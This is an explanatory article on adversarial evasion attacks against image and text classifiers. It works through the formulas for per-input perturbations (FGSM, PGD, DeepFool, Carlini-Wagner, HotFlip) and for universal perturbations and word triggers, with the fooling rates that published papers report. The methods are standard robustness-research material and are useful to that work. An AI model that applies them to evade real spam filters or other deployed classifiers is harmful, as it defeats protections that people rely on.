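# Input-specific adversarial perturbations and systematic attacks on a classifier's decision rule

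## How a classifier decides and two ways to change its answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by what they show, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or film reviews into favourable and hostile. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which learn their parameters from labelled examples. Someone who controls the input can deliberately make a trained classifier err. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these evasion attacks. They date demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and an effective gradient-based method, which also worked on neural networks, to 2013. Evasion attacks change the input to a trained model but not the model itself, unlike attacks that tamper with training.

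An attacker can evade a classifier in two ways. One is to compute a small change for one particular input. The other is to find one fixed signal, such as a faint noise pattern, a word or a written label, that pushes the classifier's answer the same way on most inputs that contain it. How much these two attacks differ depends on how a classifier reaches an answer.

### Scores, boundaries and distance

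For each input x, the classifier computes one number per class, called a score or logit, and answers with the class whose score is highest. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that these scores are very often not probabilities, although people often read them that way. Many networks convert their scores into positive numbers that sum to one, but this keeps the scores in the same order, so the label doesn't change.

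A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, so a small change to the input can change the label. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0, though only the points where no third class scores higher matter for the label. The broader term "decision rule" means the whole mapping from inputs to labels, including which features of an input raise which scores, and by how much.

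A perturbation is a change added to an input to alter the classifier's answer. The length of the shortest perturbation that works is the distance from the input to the boundary, so it is a natural measure of how fragile the classifier is at that point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimated this distance for several image classifiers and divided it by the length of the image, treated as a list of pixel values. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the ratio averaged 0.0019, or about one five-hundredth.

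Many attacks fix a norm budget, written ε, and accept any perturbation within it rather than looking for the shortest one. The budget may cap the biggest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the overall Euclidean length of the change (the ℓ2 norm). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, tried both. They allowed at most 10 units per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a length of at most 2,000, where a typical image has a length of about 50,000. The cap is a rough substitute for requiring that a person would still see the same object. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, point out that coarse patterns appear more visible than fine ones at the same budget. A norm budget means very little for a word in a review or a label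 stuck on an object, since nobody is trying to hide the change.

### The case of one straight boundary

A linear classifier can choose between two classes using a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each coordinate of the input x and b is a constant called the bias. The term w·x is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by its weight. The sign of the score determines the class. The boundary f(x) = 0 is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in higher dimensions.

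Suppose the attacker has one input x and wants the shortest perturbation r that reaches the boundary. Adding r changes the score by w·r. For a given length of r, that change is largest when r lies along w; any sideways component is wasted. So r must be some multiple t of w, and the score changes by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Setting f(x) + t‖w‖² = 0 gives t = −f(x)/‖w‖², and therefore

r(x) = −f(x)w/‖w‖².

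Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool, their algorithm for neural networks, on this formula. The formula moves an input exactly to the boundary, so in practice they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. The length of r(x) is |f(x)|/‖w‖, which depends on x, so an input with a score further from zero needs a larger perturbation to change its class.

Now let the attacker add the same vector v to everything. The score becomes

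f(x + v) = w·x + (b + w·v).

Nothing in the bracket depends on x, so adding v to every input has the same effect as changing the bias from b to b + w·v.

For example, suppose w = (3, 4), whose length is 5, with b = 0 and v = (−0.3, −0.4). Then w·v = −0.9 − 1.6 = −2.5, so every score falls by 2.5.

| Input x | Score f(x) | Shortest perturbation r(x) | Length of r(x) | Score after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
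| (1, −0.5) | 1 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | (−0.84, −1.12) | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | −3.5 |

The input that scored 1 flips, but the input that scored 7 doesn't, because it is 1.4 from the boundary and v has length 0.5. The third input is as close to the boundary as the first, but v pushes it farther away, and no negative input can become positive under this v. If a positive score means spam, the attacker gets more spam through the filter, but the filter also stops blocking some legitimate mail that it had wrongly scored between 0 and 2.5.

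A longer v would flip the rest of the positive inputs but none of the negative ones. A fixed vector can therefore fool a two-class linear classifier on only half of the data when the classes are balanced, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted in 2017. An attacker who could choose between v and −v for each input could flip every input, but would need to know which side of the boundary each one is on. The limit of one half applies only to the two-class case. With 1,000 balanced classes, a shift large enough to send every input to a single label would change 99.9% of the answers.

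In the table, every r(x) lies along w, and so does v, so the attack on one input and the attack on all of them differ only in length and sign. They can differ in other ways only when the boundary bends, so that the shortest paths to it from different inputs lie along different lines. The bend may be a smooth curve, as in a neural network, or a corner. Even a linear classifier has corners once there are three or more classes, because flat pieces then enclose the region of each class, and the nearest piece varies from input to input. A bend doesn't in itself make a classifier easier to fool, though. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), an overview of research on robustness, stresses that robustness depends on how far away the boundary is, whatever its shape.

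The linear case also explains how very small changes can be enough. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, an attacker does best by moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example above, a cap of 0.4 allows (−0.4, −0.4), which lowers the score by 2.8, slightly more than v does. The effect is small with two coordinates, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observed that the change in score can grow in proportion to the number of coordinates while the cap stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates.

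### Counting successes

An untargeted attack aims for any change of answer. Researchers usually measure it by the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. Papers don't always count the same thing under this and similar names. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image classifiers, counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Co and colleagues count every wrong answer after the attack, including those that were already wrong.

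Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A perturbation changes the label on 36 of those 80 and on 14 of the other 20, and 4 of the 14 become correct. The fooling rate is 50%. The definition in *SAIPAS* gives 36 out of 80, or 45%, and the count used by Co and colleagues gives 52%. The difference between these measures matters most for weak attacks. When Co and colleagues tested plain random noise on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the median error was 27.0%, but the model got 22.3% wrong with no noise at all.

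A targeted attack aims for one particular label, and its targeted success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive that label. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten equal classes, a perturbation that did nothing would score about 10% against an accurate classifier. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) reports rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, using single patterns that were almost imperceptible.

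Any such figure also depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has all the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how each score responds to a small change in each coordinate. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Li and colleagues further divide attackers who see outputs into those who see the scores and those who see only the final label. The NIST taxonomy adds a gray-box range for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

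### How many inputs, and what it takes to find the signal

Here, "systematic attack" means any fixed signal that shifts the scores in a similar way on most inputs. It is not a standard term. The NIST glossary does not list it, and the nearest entry is "functional attack", an attack optimized for a set of data rather than for each data point. "Functional" fits poorly here because it implies optimization, and a person can think up a misleading written label without optimizing anything. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses "universal attack" and explains it as input-agnostic, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still uses both words. The 2016 paper on universal perturbations uses the word "systematic", but applies it to the algorithm.

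As that last point shows, the contrast tends to conflate how many inputs a signal works on with whether finding it required information about the decision boundary. An attack on one input sometimes exploits fine detail of the boundary while a fixed signal exploits something cruder, but generality and required information can also vary independently. The taxonomy of Co and colleagues sensibly separates a perturbation's generality from the attacker's knowledge.

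Attacks vary in how specific the perturbation is to an input and in how much the attacker knows about the decision boundary. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns models that read images of tissue, distinguishes perturbations made for one image patch, for one diagnostic class, and for any image. The attacker may have full gradients, only scores, only labels, or no information about the boundary. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) draws its main distinction by whether the attacker needs the exact input. Using a universal perturbation does not require the exact input, but preparing it may have required full access to the model.

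| Signal | Inputs it works on | What finding it took |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool perturbation | One image | Gradients at that image |
| Best of 1,000 noise patterns, chosen for each image | One image | The model's label after each try |
| Universal perturbation of 2016 | Most images | Gradients at many images |
| Noise pattern drawn at random from a graphics formula | Often more than half of images | Nothing from the model |
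| The trigger word "nobody" | Nearly all sentence pairs of one class | Gradients of two models |
| The word "no" | Nearly all sentence pairs of one class | Word statistics of the dataset |

A universal perturbation is one small pattern added to every input. The 2016 algorithm builds it from steps that each move one image to the decision boundary, so it uses the same kind of information as a perturbation computed for a single input. Other methods, which the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls data-independent, use no images but may still need the model.

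Co and colleagues made noise patterns without consulting the classifier's decision boundary. They used Perlin noise, a formula that film-makers use to generate natural-looking textures, and drew its four parameters at random. With each pixel changed by at most 16 units, the median pattern raised the error of Inception v3 to 57.7%, compared with 27.0% for plain random noise, so a single small pattern can work on a large share of images. The same patterns can also be used against single inputs. When the attacker could try all 1,000 on each image and keep whichever worked, the error rose to 93.6%. Choosing a pattern this way requires only the model's top label.

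Triggers are short sequences of words or tokens that push a text classifier towards one answer whatever text they accompany. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for them with gradients averaged over batches of examples. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They ran a separate search for a trigger that would make the classifier label negative reviews as positive, and found "comedy comedy blutarsky". The need for a separate trigger in each direction is consistent with the linear example, where a fixed shift flips answers only one way.

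Their results on sentence pairs show that triggers can be hard to separate from misleading cues, which are plainly visible features that a classifier has learned to rely on too heavily. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or neither. The gradient search returned "nobody", and putting that word before the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.46% to 0.15%. Wallace and colleagues then tried choosing words without the search. They ranked words by how strongly each was associated with the label "contradiction" in the dataset, tried some from the top of the list, and found that "no" cut the same model's accuracy to 2.26%. Counting words did nearly as well as following gradients, and "nobody" itself ranked highest by the same kind of count. A written label on an object is similar to "no" because an attacker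 can guess that it will work from how people label things, without looking inside the model.

The shortcut doesn't work well for models that answer questions about a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues built triggers for these models from the words that most often appear near correct answers, and the best of these did only slightly better than inserting the false answer on its own. The gradient search had found something that the word counts didn't capture.

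## Perturbations computed for one input

An attacker with white-box access and one input to disguise has an optimization problem to solve. Li and colleagues divide most gradient attacks by how they state it. The attacker can fix a norm budget and look for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse on y. L is usually the cross-entropy loss used in training, which is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in y (its rescaled score for that label). The attacker can instead drop the budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer.

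### One step along the signs of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, solves the budgeted problem approximately in a single step. It treats the loss as a straight line near x, with the gradient in the role of the weights. As with a linear classifier, the best move under a per-pixel cap is then the full ε in every coordinate, with the signs taken from the gradient:

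δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) reverses the sign of the step and replaces y with the attacker's chosen label t. The resulting perturbation, δ = −ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), lowers the loss for t.

A two-coordinate classifier with a bent boundary is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the score be f(x) = x₁x₂, with class A where it is positive and class B where it is negative, so the boundary is the two axes. The input (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.1 and belongs to class A. The gradient of the score is (x₂, x₁), which is (0.5, 0.2) at this input. The loss for label A rises as the score falls, so both components of the loss gradient are negative, and using only their signs with ε = 0.25 gives the perturbation (−0.25, −0.25). The input moves to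 (−0.05, 0.25), where the score is −0.0125 and the class is B. The straight-line approximation gives a lower score, 0.1 − 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.2) = −0.075, because it ignores the change in the gradient along the way.

With two coordinates, ε has to be large compared with the input, but it can be tiny in an image because an image has many more coordinates. If the gradient of the score has n coordinates of average absolute size m, the step changes the score by about εmn. The colour image mentioned earlier has n = 150,528. If m = 0.001 and ε = 0.007, each coordinate contributes only seven millionths on average, but the contributions all have the same sign and add up to about 1.05.

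The best-known demonstration of FGSM used an image of a panda, which GoogLeNet recognized with 57.7% confidence. After a step with an ε of 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces these figures. The change to each coordinate corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

The method is exact on a linear two-class model, because its straight-line approximation matches the model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* applied it to a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. Every three received the same perturbation and every seven received its negative, as expected from the linear case in the previous section. A single step can also greatly reduce the accuracy of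 neural networks, which are not linear. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), FGSM with ε at 8/255 of the pixel range cut the accuracy of a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, from 97.28% to 22.58% on CIFAR-10.

A bigger step doesn't reliably cause more errors. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet error rates of around 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 units per pixel. The two-coordinate example shows one way this can happen. With ε = 0.6, the single step takes (0.2, 0.5) to (−0.4, −0.1). The point has crossed both axes, so the score is 0.04 and the answer is A again.

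### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which is also a form of projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π projects the result back into the allowed region. Under a per-pixel cap, it clips any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value. A single step with α = ε is FGSM. On the example above, with the same budget of 0.6, four steps of 0.15 pass through (0.05, 0.35), (−0.10, 0.20) and (−0.25, 0.35) and end at (−0.40, 0.50), where the score is −0.20. The second coordinate reverses direction after the second step because its gradient has changed sign.

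The improvement on real networks is large. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran both methods on an undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of the images and ten-step I-FGSM on 99.6%. A version with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the earlier gradients, reached 99.9%, and several other variants reached 100%. An attacker with full access and this budget can therefore expect to succeed on practically any image, although the budget is generous, at about 6% of the pixel range. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, note that gradient methods tend to push a substantial fraction of coordinates close to the limit of ±ε, which leaves visible colour speckle.

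An iterated attack could still get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images of digits or small objects. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, at angles near 90 degrees. One input therefore has many different perturbations that are almost equally damaging, and some of them point against the gradient at the original input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their restarts support this, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out isolated maxima that gradient methods fail to find.

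These results bear on why the perturbations exist, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more breaks between pieces along the FGSM direction than along random ones. It concluded that this falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's score along the line from an original image to its perturbed version, for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. They found that the score changed mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

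The two findings are compatible because a line with many slight kinks can still be nearly straight. The score appears close enough to linear for a gradient to be useful some distance from the original input, but the stricter claim that the original and perturbed inputs lie on the same linear piece is wrong. The gap between 49.2% and 99.6% suggests that a budget of 16/255 often exceeds the distance over which the gradient is useful.

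### Looking for the smallest perturbation

DeepFool repeatedly applies the formula for a straight boundary, r = −f(x)w/‖w‖². At each step, it replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the current point, using the gradient as w, and moves to the approximation's boundary. It stops when the label changes.

On the two-coordinate example, the first step from (0.2, 0.5) is −0.1 × (0.5, 0.2)/0.29, or about (−0.172, −0.069), which lowers the score from 0.1 to 0.012. A second step brings the input almost exactly to the boundary, with a total perturbation of about (−0.200, −0.071) and a length of 0.212. This is 6% longer than the shortest possible perturbation, (−0.2, 0), which goes straight to the axis and has a length of 0.2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the true minimum.

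With more than two classes, the algorithm also has to choose which boundary to aim for. For each class k other than the current one, it takes the gap between the two scores and divides it by the length of the difference between their gradients:

distance to class k ≈ |fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖,

where c is the current class. It then moves towards the class with the smallest result, which need not be the one with the second-highest score. A runner-up that trails by 1 is 0.5 away if the gradient difference has length 2. A class that trails by 2 is only 0.2 away if the length is 10. Since DeepFool picks the destination itself, it is an untargeted attack.

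In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, FGSM perturbations ranged from 3.5 times as long as DeepFool's, on a small digit classifier, to about 25 times as long, on GoogLeNet. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. The length comparison somewhat favors DeepFool because it measures Euclidean length, whereas FGSM limits the change to each pixel. It also uses a single ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images, so most images are perturbed more than necessary.

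Carlini and Wagner put more computation into the same search and let the attacker choose the target class t. Their Euclidean version solves

minimize ‖δ‖² + c·g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Z stands for the scores, so g is how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's. Once the target leads by κ, g stops falling and the search can only reduce the length of δ. Setting κ = 0 gives the smallest perturbation, while a higher κ makes the misclassification more confident. To keep every pixel valid, Carlini and Wagner write the perturbed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w instead of δ.

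The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search hardly changes the image, and if it is too large, the search moves the image farther than necessary to cross the boundary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of different objectives, they tried 20 values of c per attack and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, a total of 200,000 steps per image, compared with one for FGSM. They report that 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the best result.

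Of the seven versions of g tested, the best gave perturbations about three times better than the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used. The gradient of this loss averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest successful perturbation, so no single value of c worked throughout the search. Using the gap between scores as g avoids this problem. FGSM and PGD also largely avoid it, even with the cross-entropy loss, because they use only the gradient's sign.

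The attack succeeded on 100% of the images that Carlini and Wagner tried. That figure means little without the size of the perturbations, because the method doesn't limit it. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

### What ties a perturbation to its input

All four methods start with a gradient at x, and the gradient of a curved function changes with x. In the two-coordinate example, the input (−0.2, −0.5) also scores 0.1 and belongs to class A, but its gradient is (−0.5, −0.2). FGSM with ε = 0.25 therefore adds (0.25, 0.25), the opposite of what it added to (0.2, 0.5). If the attacker reuses the first perturbation on this second input, the score rises to 0.3375, which increases the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

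The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of a minimal perturbation shows the boundary's orientation only near the point where they meet. DeepFool and the Euclidean Carlini-Wagner attack approximate this direction. FGSM is less exact because it keeps only the signs of the gradient's components. At (0.2, 0.5), its step is 23 degrees away from the gradient.

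*Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the 2016 paper that introduced universal perturbations, tested how well a perturbation computed for one image works on others. It computed two perturbations for a randomly chosen image, one with DeepFool and one with FGSM, scaled each to a range of lengths, and added each separately to the ImageNet validation images, which CaffeNet then classified. At a length of 2,000, the universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels and a random vector changed 10%. At comparable lengths, the two single-image perturbations changed far fewer labels than the universal one.

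They did so even though the borrowed perturbation was greatly magnified. DeepFool's perturbations for CaffeNet averaged 0.27% of the length of the image, or roughly 135 for a typical image. At 2,000, the borrowed perturbation was about fifteen times as long as would normally be enough for its original image. To get DeepFool's efficiency on a new image, an attacker has to run it again, with access to the model.

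This result fits poorly with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which concluded that perturbations generalize across clean examples because the direction matters more than the exact point. That conclusion holds for a linear two-class model, up to the sign. The curves show that it holds only weakly for an ImageNet network, at least when the direction comes from a single image. There is a direction that works for most images, but the attacker has to search across many images to find it.

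### Random noise and worst-case noise

A tiny perturbation can change the classifier's answer, but ordinary noise usually doesn't, as the 10% for a random vector suggests. This is because noise almost never points in a direction that would change the answer.

Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the input. A step of length t in a random direction gets closer to the boundary only through its component perpendicular to it. In d dimensions, the squared components of a direction of length one add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average and a typical component is about 1/√d. Reaching the boundary therefore takes

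t ≈ √d · r,

where the attacker may step either forwards or backwards along the random line. For the ImageNet networks, √d is about 400. The sum over pixels above gives the same ratio. If all the gradient coordinates have the same size, random signs make most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in score is 0.0027 instead of 1.05, or 388 times smaller.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for linear classifiers, up to constants and with high probability, and extended it to curved boundaries. The extension requires the boundary between each nearby pair of classes to be nearly flat relative to its distance from the input. Corners where several classes meet don't violate this condition, since it applies to one pair at a time.

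Fawzi and colleagues also covered the cases in between, where the attacker is limited to a random subspace of m dimensions but can choose the worst perturbation within it. The required length is about √(d/m) · r, where r is the minimum length without this limit. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to notice. They also built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" and hid it in a photograph, which the network labelled a pineapple.

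Measurements on four image networks agreed closely with the formula. With m at one hundredth of d, the average required length was 1.04 to 1.10 times the prediction. The measurements did not cover smaller subspaces. For a single random direction, the theorem's constants allow a much wider range of lengths, so the factor of 400 is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### When the input is text

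Text leaves no room for a small step. A character is either "d" or "P", and nothing lies between them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, nevertheless found a use for the gradient. Their classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1, and the gradient gives an estimate of what the swap does to the loss:

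estimated change = ∂L/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position, and the attacker makes the swap with the highest value. The estimate is linear but a swap is a discrete change, so the method recomputes the gradient after each swap. It also uses beam search to track several promising sequences of edits at once. The method treats insertions and deletions as a series of swaps, since they shift the characters that follow.

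Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed the classifier's prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it succeeded on 98.16% of the test items. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Swapping whole words is much harder, because a new word can change what the text means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only between words of the same part of speech that the classifier represents similarly, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules and with at most two swaps per review, they found 41 successful attacks, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. Some made a positive word stronger.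 In one hostile review, replacing "good" with "terrific" in "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse" changed the classifier's answer.

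## One perturbation that works on most inputs

The attacks in the previous section compute a new perturbation for every input. A universal perturbation is a single vector v computed in advance, so the attacker only has to add v to each new image. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) added one precomputed pattern to live video from a phone. VGG-16, an ImageNet network, classified the coffee mug in the video as a ping-pong ball in frame after frame.

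The 2016 paper *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* sets two conditions on v:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ ρ.

Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives x, P is the probability over the relevant inputs (natural photographs, in this case), and ρ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. The second condition allows the perturbation to fail on some inputs.

### Building the vector one image at a time

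The 2016 algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest additional perturbation r that changes the label of x + v, and replaces v with v + r. If the new v exceeds the norm limit, the algorithm projects it back to within the limit, which for the Euclidean norm means scaling it down. It passes through the sample repeatedly until the fooling rate on the sample reaches ρ.

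Later pushes and the projection can both undo earlier pushes. Suppose there are three images, v has two coordinates, and the Euclidean budget is 0.5. The label of image A changes once the first coordinate reaches 0.3, that of image B once the second coordinate reaches 0.4, and that of image C once the first coordinate falls to −0.2. The push for A makes v = (0.3, 0), and the push for B makes it (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and works on both. C then needs a push of (−0.5, 0), which makes v = (−0.2, 0.4). This works on B and C but no longer on A. No vector works on both A and C, so the algorithm would never stop if ρ were above two thirds. With a budget of 0.4, the projection after B's push would shrink v to (0.24, 0.32), which works on neither A nor B.

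A real image has far more coordinates, which leaves more freedom to find one perturbation that works on many images. There can also be many such perturbations. Five shuffles of the same sample produced five for GoogLeNet, with an angle of at least 84 degrees between any two. None of them is necessarily the shortest possible, because the algorithm is greedy.

A greedy method can do better than taking the smallest push each time. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant by Dai and Shu that prefers a push in a similar direction to the previous one, which raised the fooling rate by 9%. But recomputing each push from x + v does seem to matter. In the 2016 paper, a sum of perturbations computed separately for each image changed far fewer of CaffeNet's labels than a universal perturbation of comparable length.

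### Fooling rates on six networks

The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet training images to build each perturbation, or about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. These are the fooling rates on the validation images under the two budgets:

| Network | At most 10 units per pixel | Length at most 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
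| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The rates on the images used to build v were at most 2.4 percentage points higher, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted to their sample. The table is a poor guide to which network is most robust, because VGG-16 has the second-lowest rate under the pixel cap but the highest under the length limit.

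From a sample of only 500 images, the algorithm built a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of the validation images. At least half of the 1,000 classes had no image in that sample.

### Dominant labels

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* also examined which labels the altered images received. Its graph for GoogLeNet has an arrow from class i to class j whenever the perturbation caused most images of class i to be classified as j. The graph splits into separate clusters, and most of the arrows in each cluster point to a single label, which the paper calls a dominant label. The algorithm doesn't target these labels, since DeepFool moves each image towards whichever class is nearest at the time.

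If each image had merely crossed its own nearest boundary, the new labels should have been much more varied. A linear classifier with many classes shows how a fixed vector can concentrate them. Its score for class k is fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, so

fₖ(x + v) = fₖ(x) + wₖ·v.

The last term doesn't depend on x, so it raises or lowers a given class's score by the same amount for every image. If it raises one class's score a lot, the classifier assigns images from many other classes to that class. This is the many-class version of changing the bias, so it alters the decision rule as a whole.

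The resemblance is only partial, because the bonuses in a neural network vary from image to image, and GoogLeNet had several dominant labels where a large uniform shift would have produced one. The paper offers a different but compatible hypothesis, that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. It attributes the existence of universal perturbations to correlations between the decision boundaries near different images.

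### Using many images in each step

DeepFool is slow, and the 2016 algorithm runs it on one image at a time. Most later methods instead adjust v by gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's parameters:

maximize (1/m) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

where m is the number of images. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) gets such an attack from PGD by averaging the loss over a new batch of images at each step. Parts of the gradient that are peculiar to one image tend to cancel out in the average, while parts that many images share add up.

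*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that because cross-entropy has no upper limit, an optimizer can raise the average loss by making the classifier extremely wrong about a single image. Suppose there are 100 images in ten classes. A loss of 3 means about 5% confidence in the correct label, so another class must score higher and the image is misclassified. A perturbation that raises every loss to 3 produces 100 errors and an average of 3. Another that raises one loss to 400 and leaves the rest near zero produces only one error but an average of 4, so maximizing the average would favor it. To fix this, the paper clips each image's loss. With a cap of 3, the second perturbation's average drops to 0.03.

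Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, get a similar effect by using the gap between the original label's score and the highest other score. They set this gap to zero once the label has changed, so an image that already has a wrong label stops influencing v. Changing each pixel by at most 10 units, their method reached fooling rates of 93.7% on VGG-16, 94.2% on VGG-19 and 90.2% on ResNet-152. The best later results in the 2021 survey are 97.4% for VGG-16 and 96.4% for VGG-19. The 2016 rates of about 78% for these two networks were therefore due more to a weak search than to any resistance in the networks.

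An attacker can also train a second network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. The 2020 survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* describes the Universal Adversarial Network of Hayes and Danezis, in which the generator turns 100 random numbers into a pattern. The attacker scales this pattern to the budget and adds it to an image. The classifier's output on the altered image is used to compute the generator's training loss, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. New random numbers give a new pattern, so the attacker can produce many universal perturbations.

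A generator could learn to ignore its random input and always return the same pattern. The second example, NAG, discourages this with a diversity loss, which rewards the generator when different patterns applied to the same image produce very different internal representations in the classifier. NAG reached a fooling rate of 90.37% on GoogLeNet and 77.57% on VGG-16, the latter slightly below the 2016 algorithm's result. Direct gradient methods usually do better and don't require training a second network, so the main reason to use a generator is to produce varied patterns.

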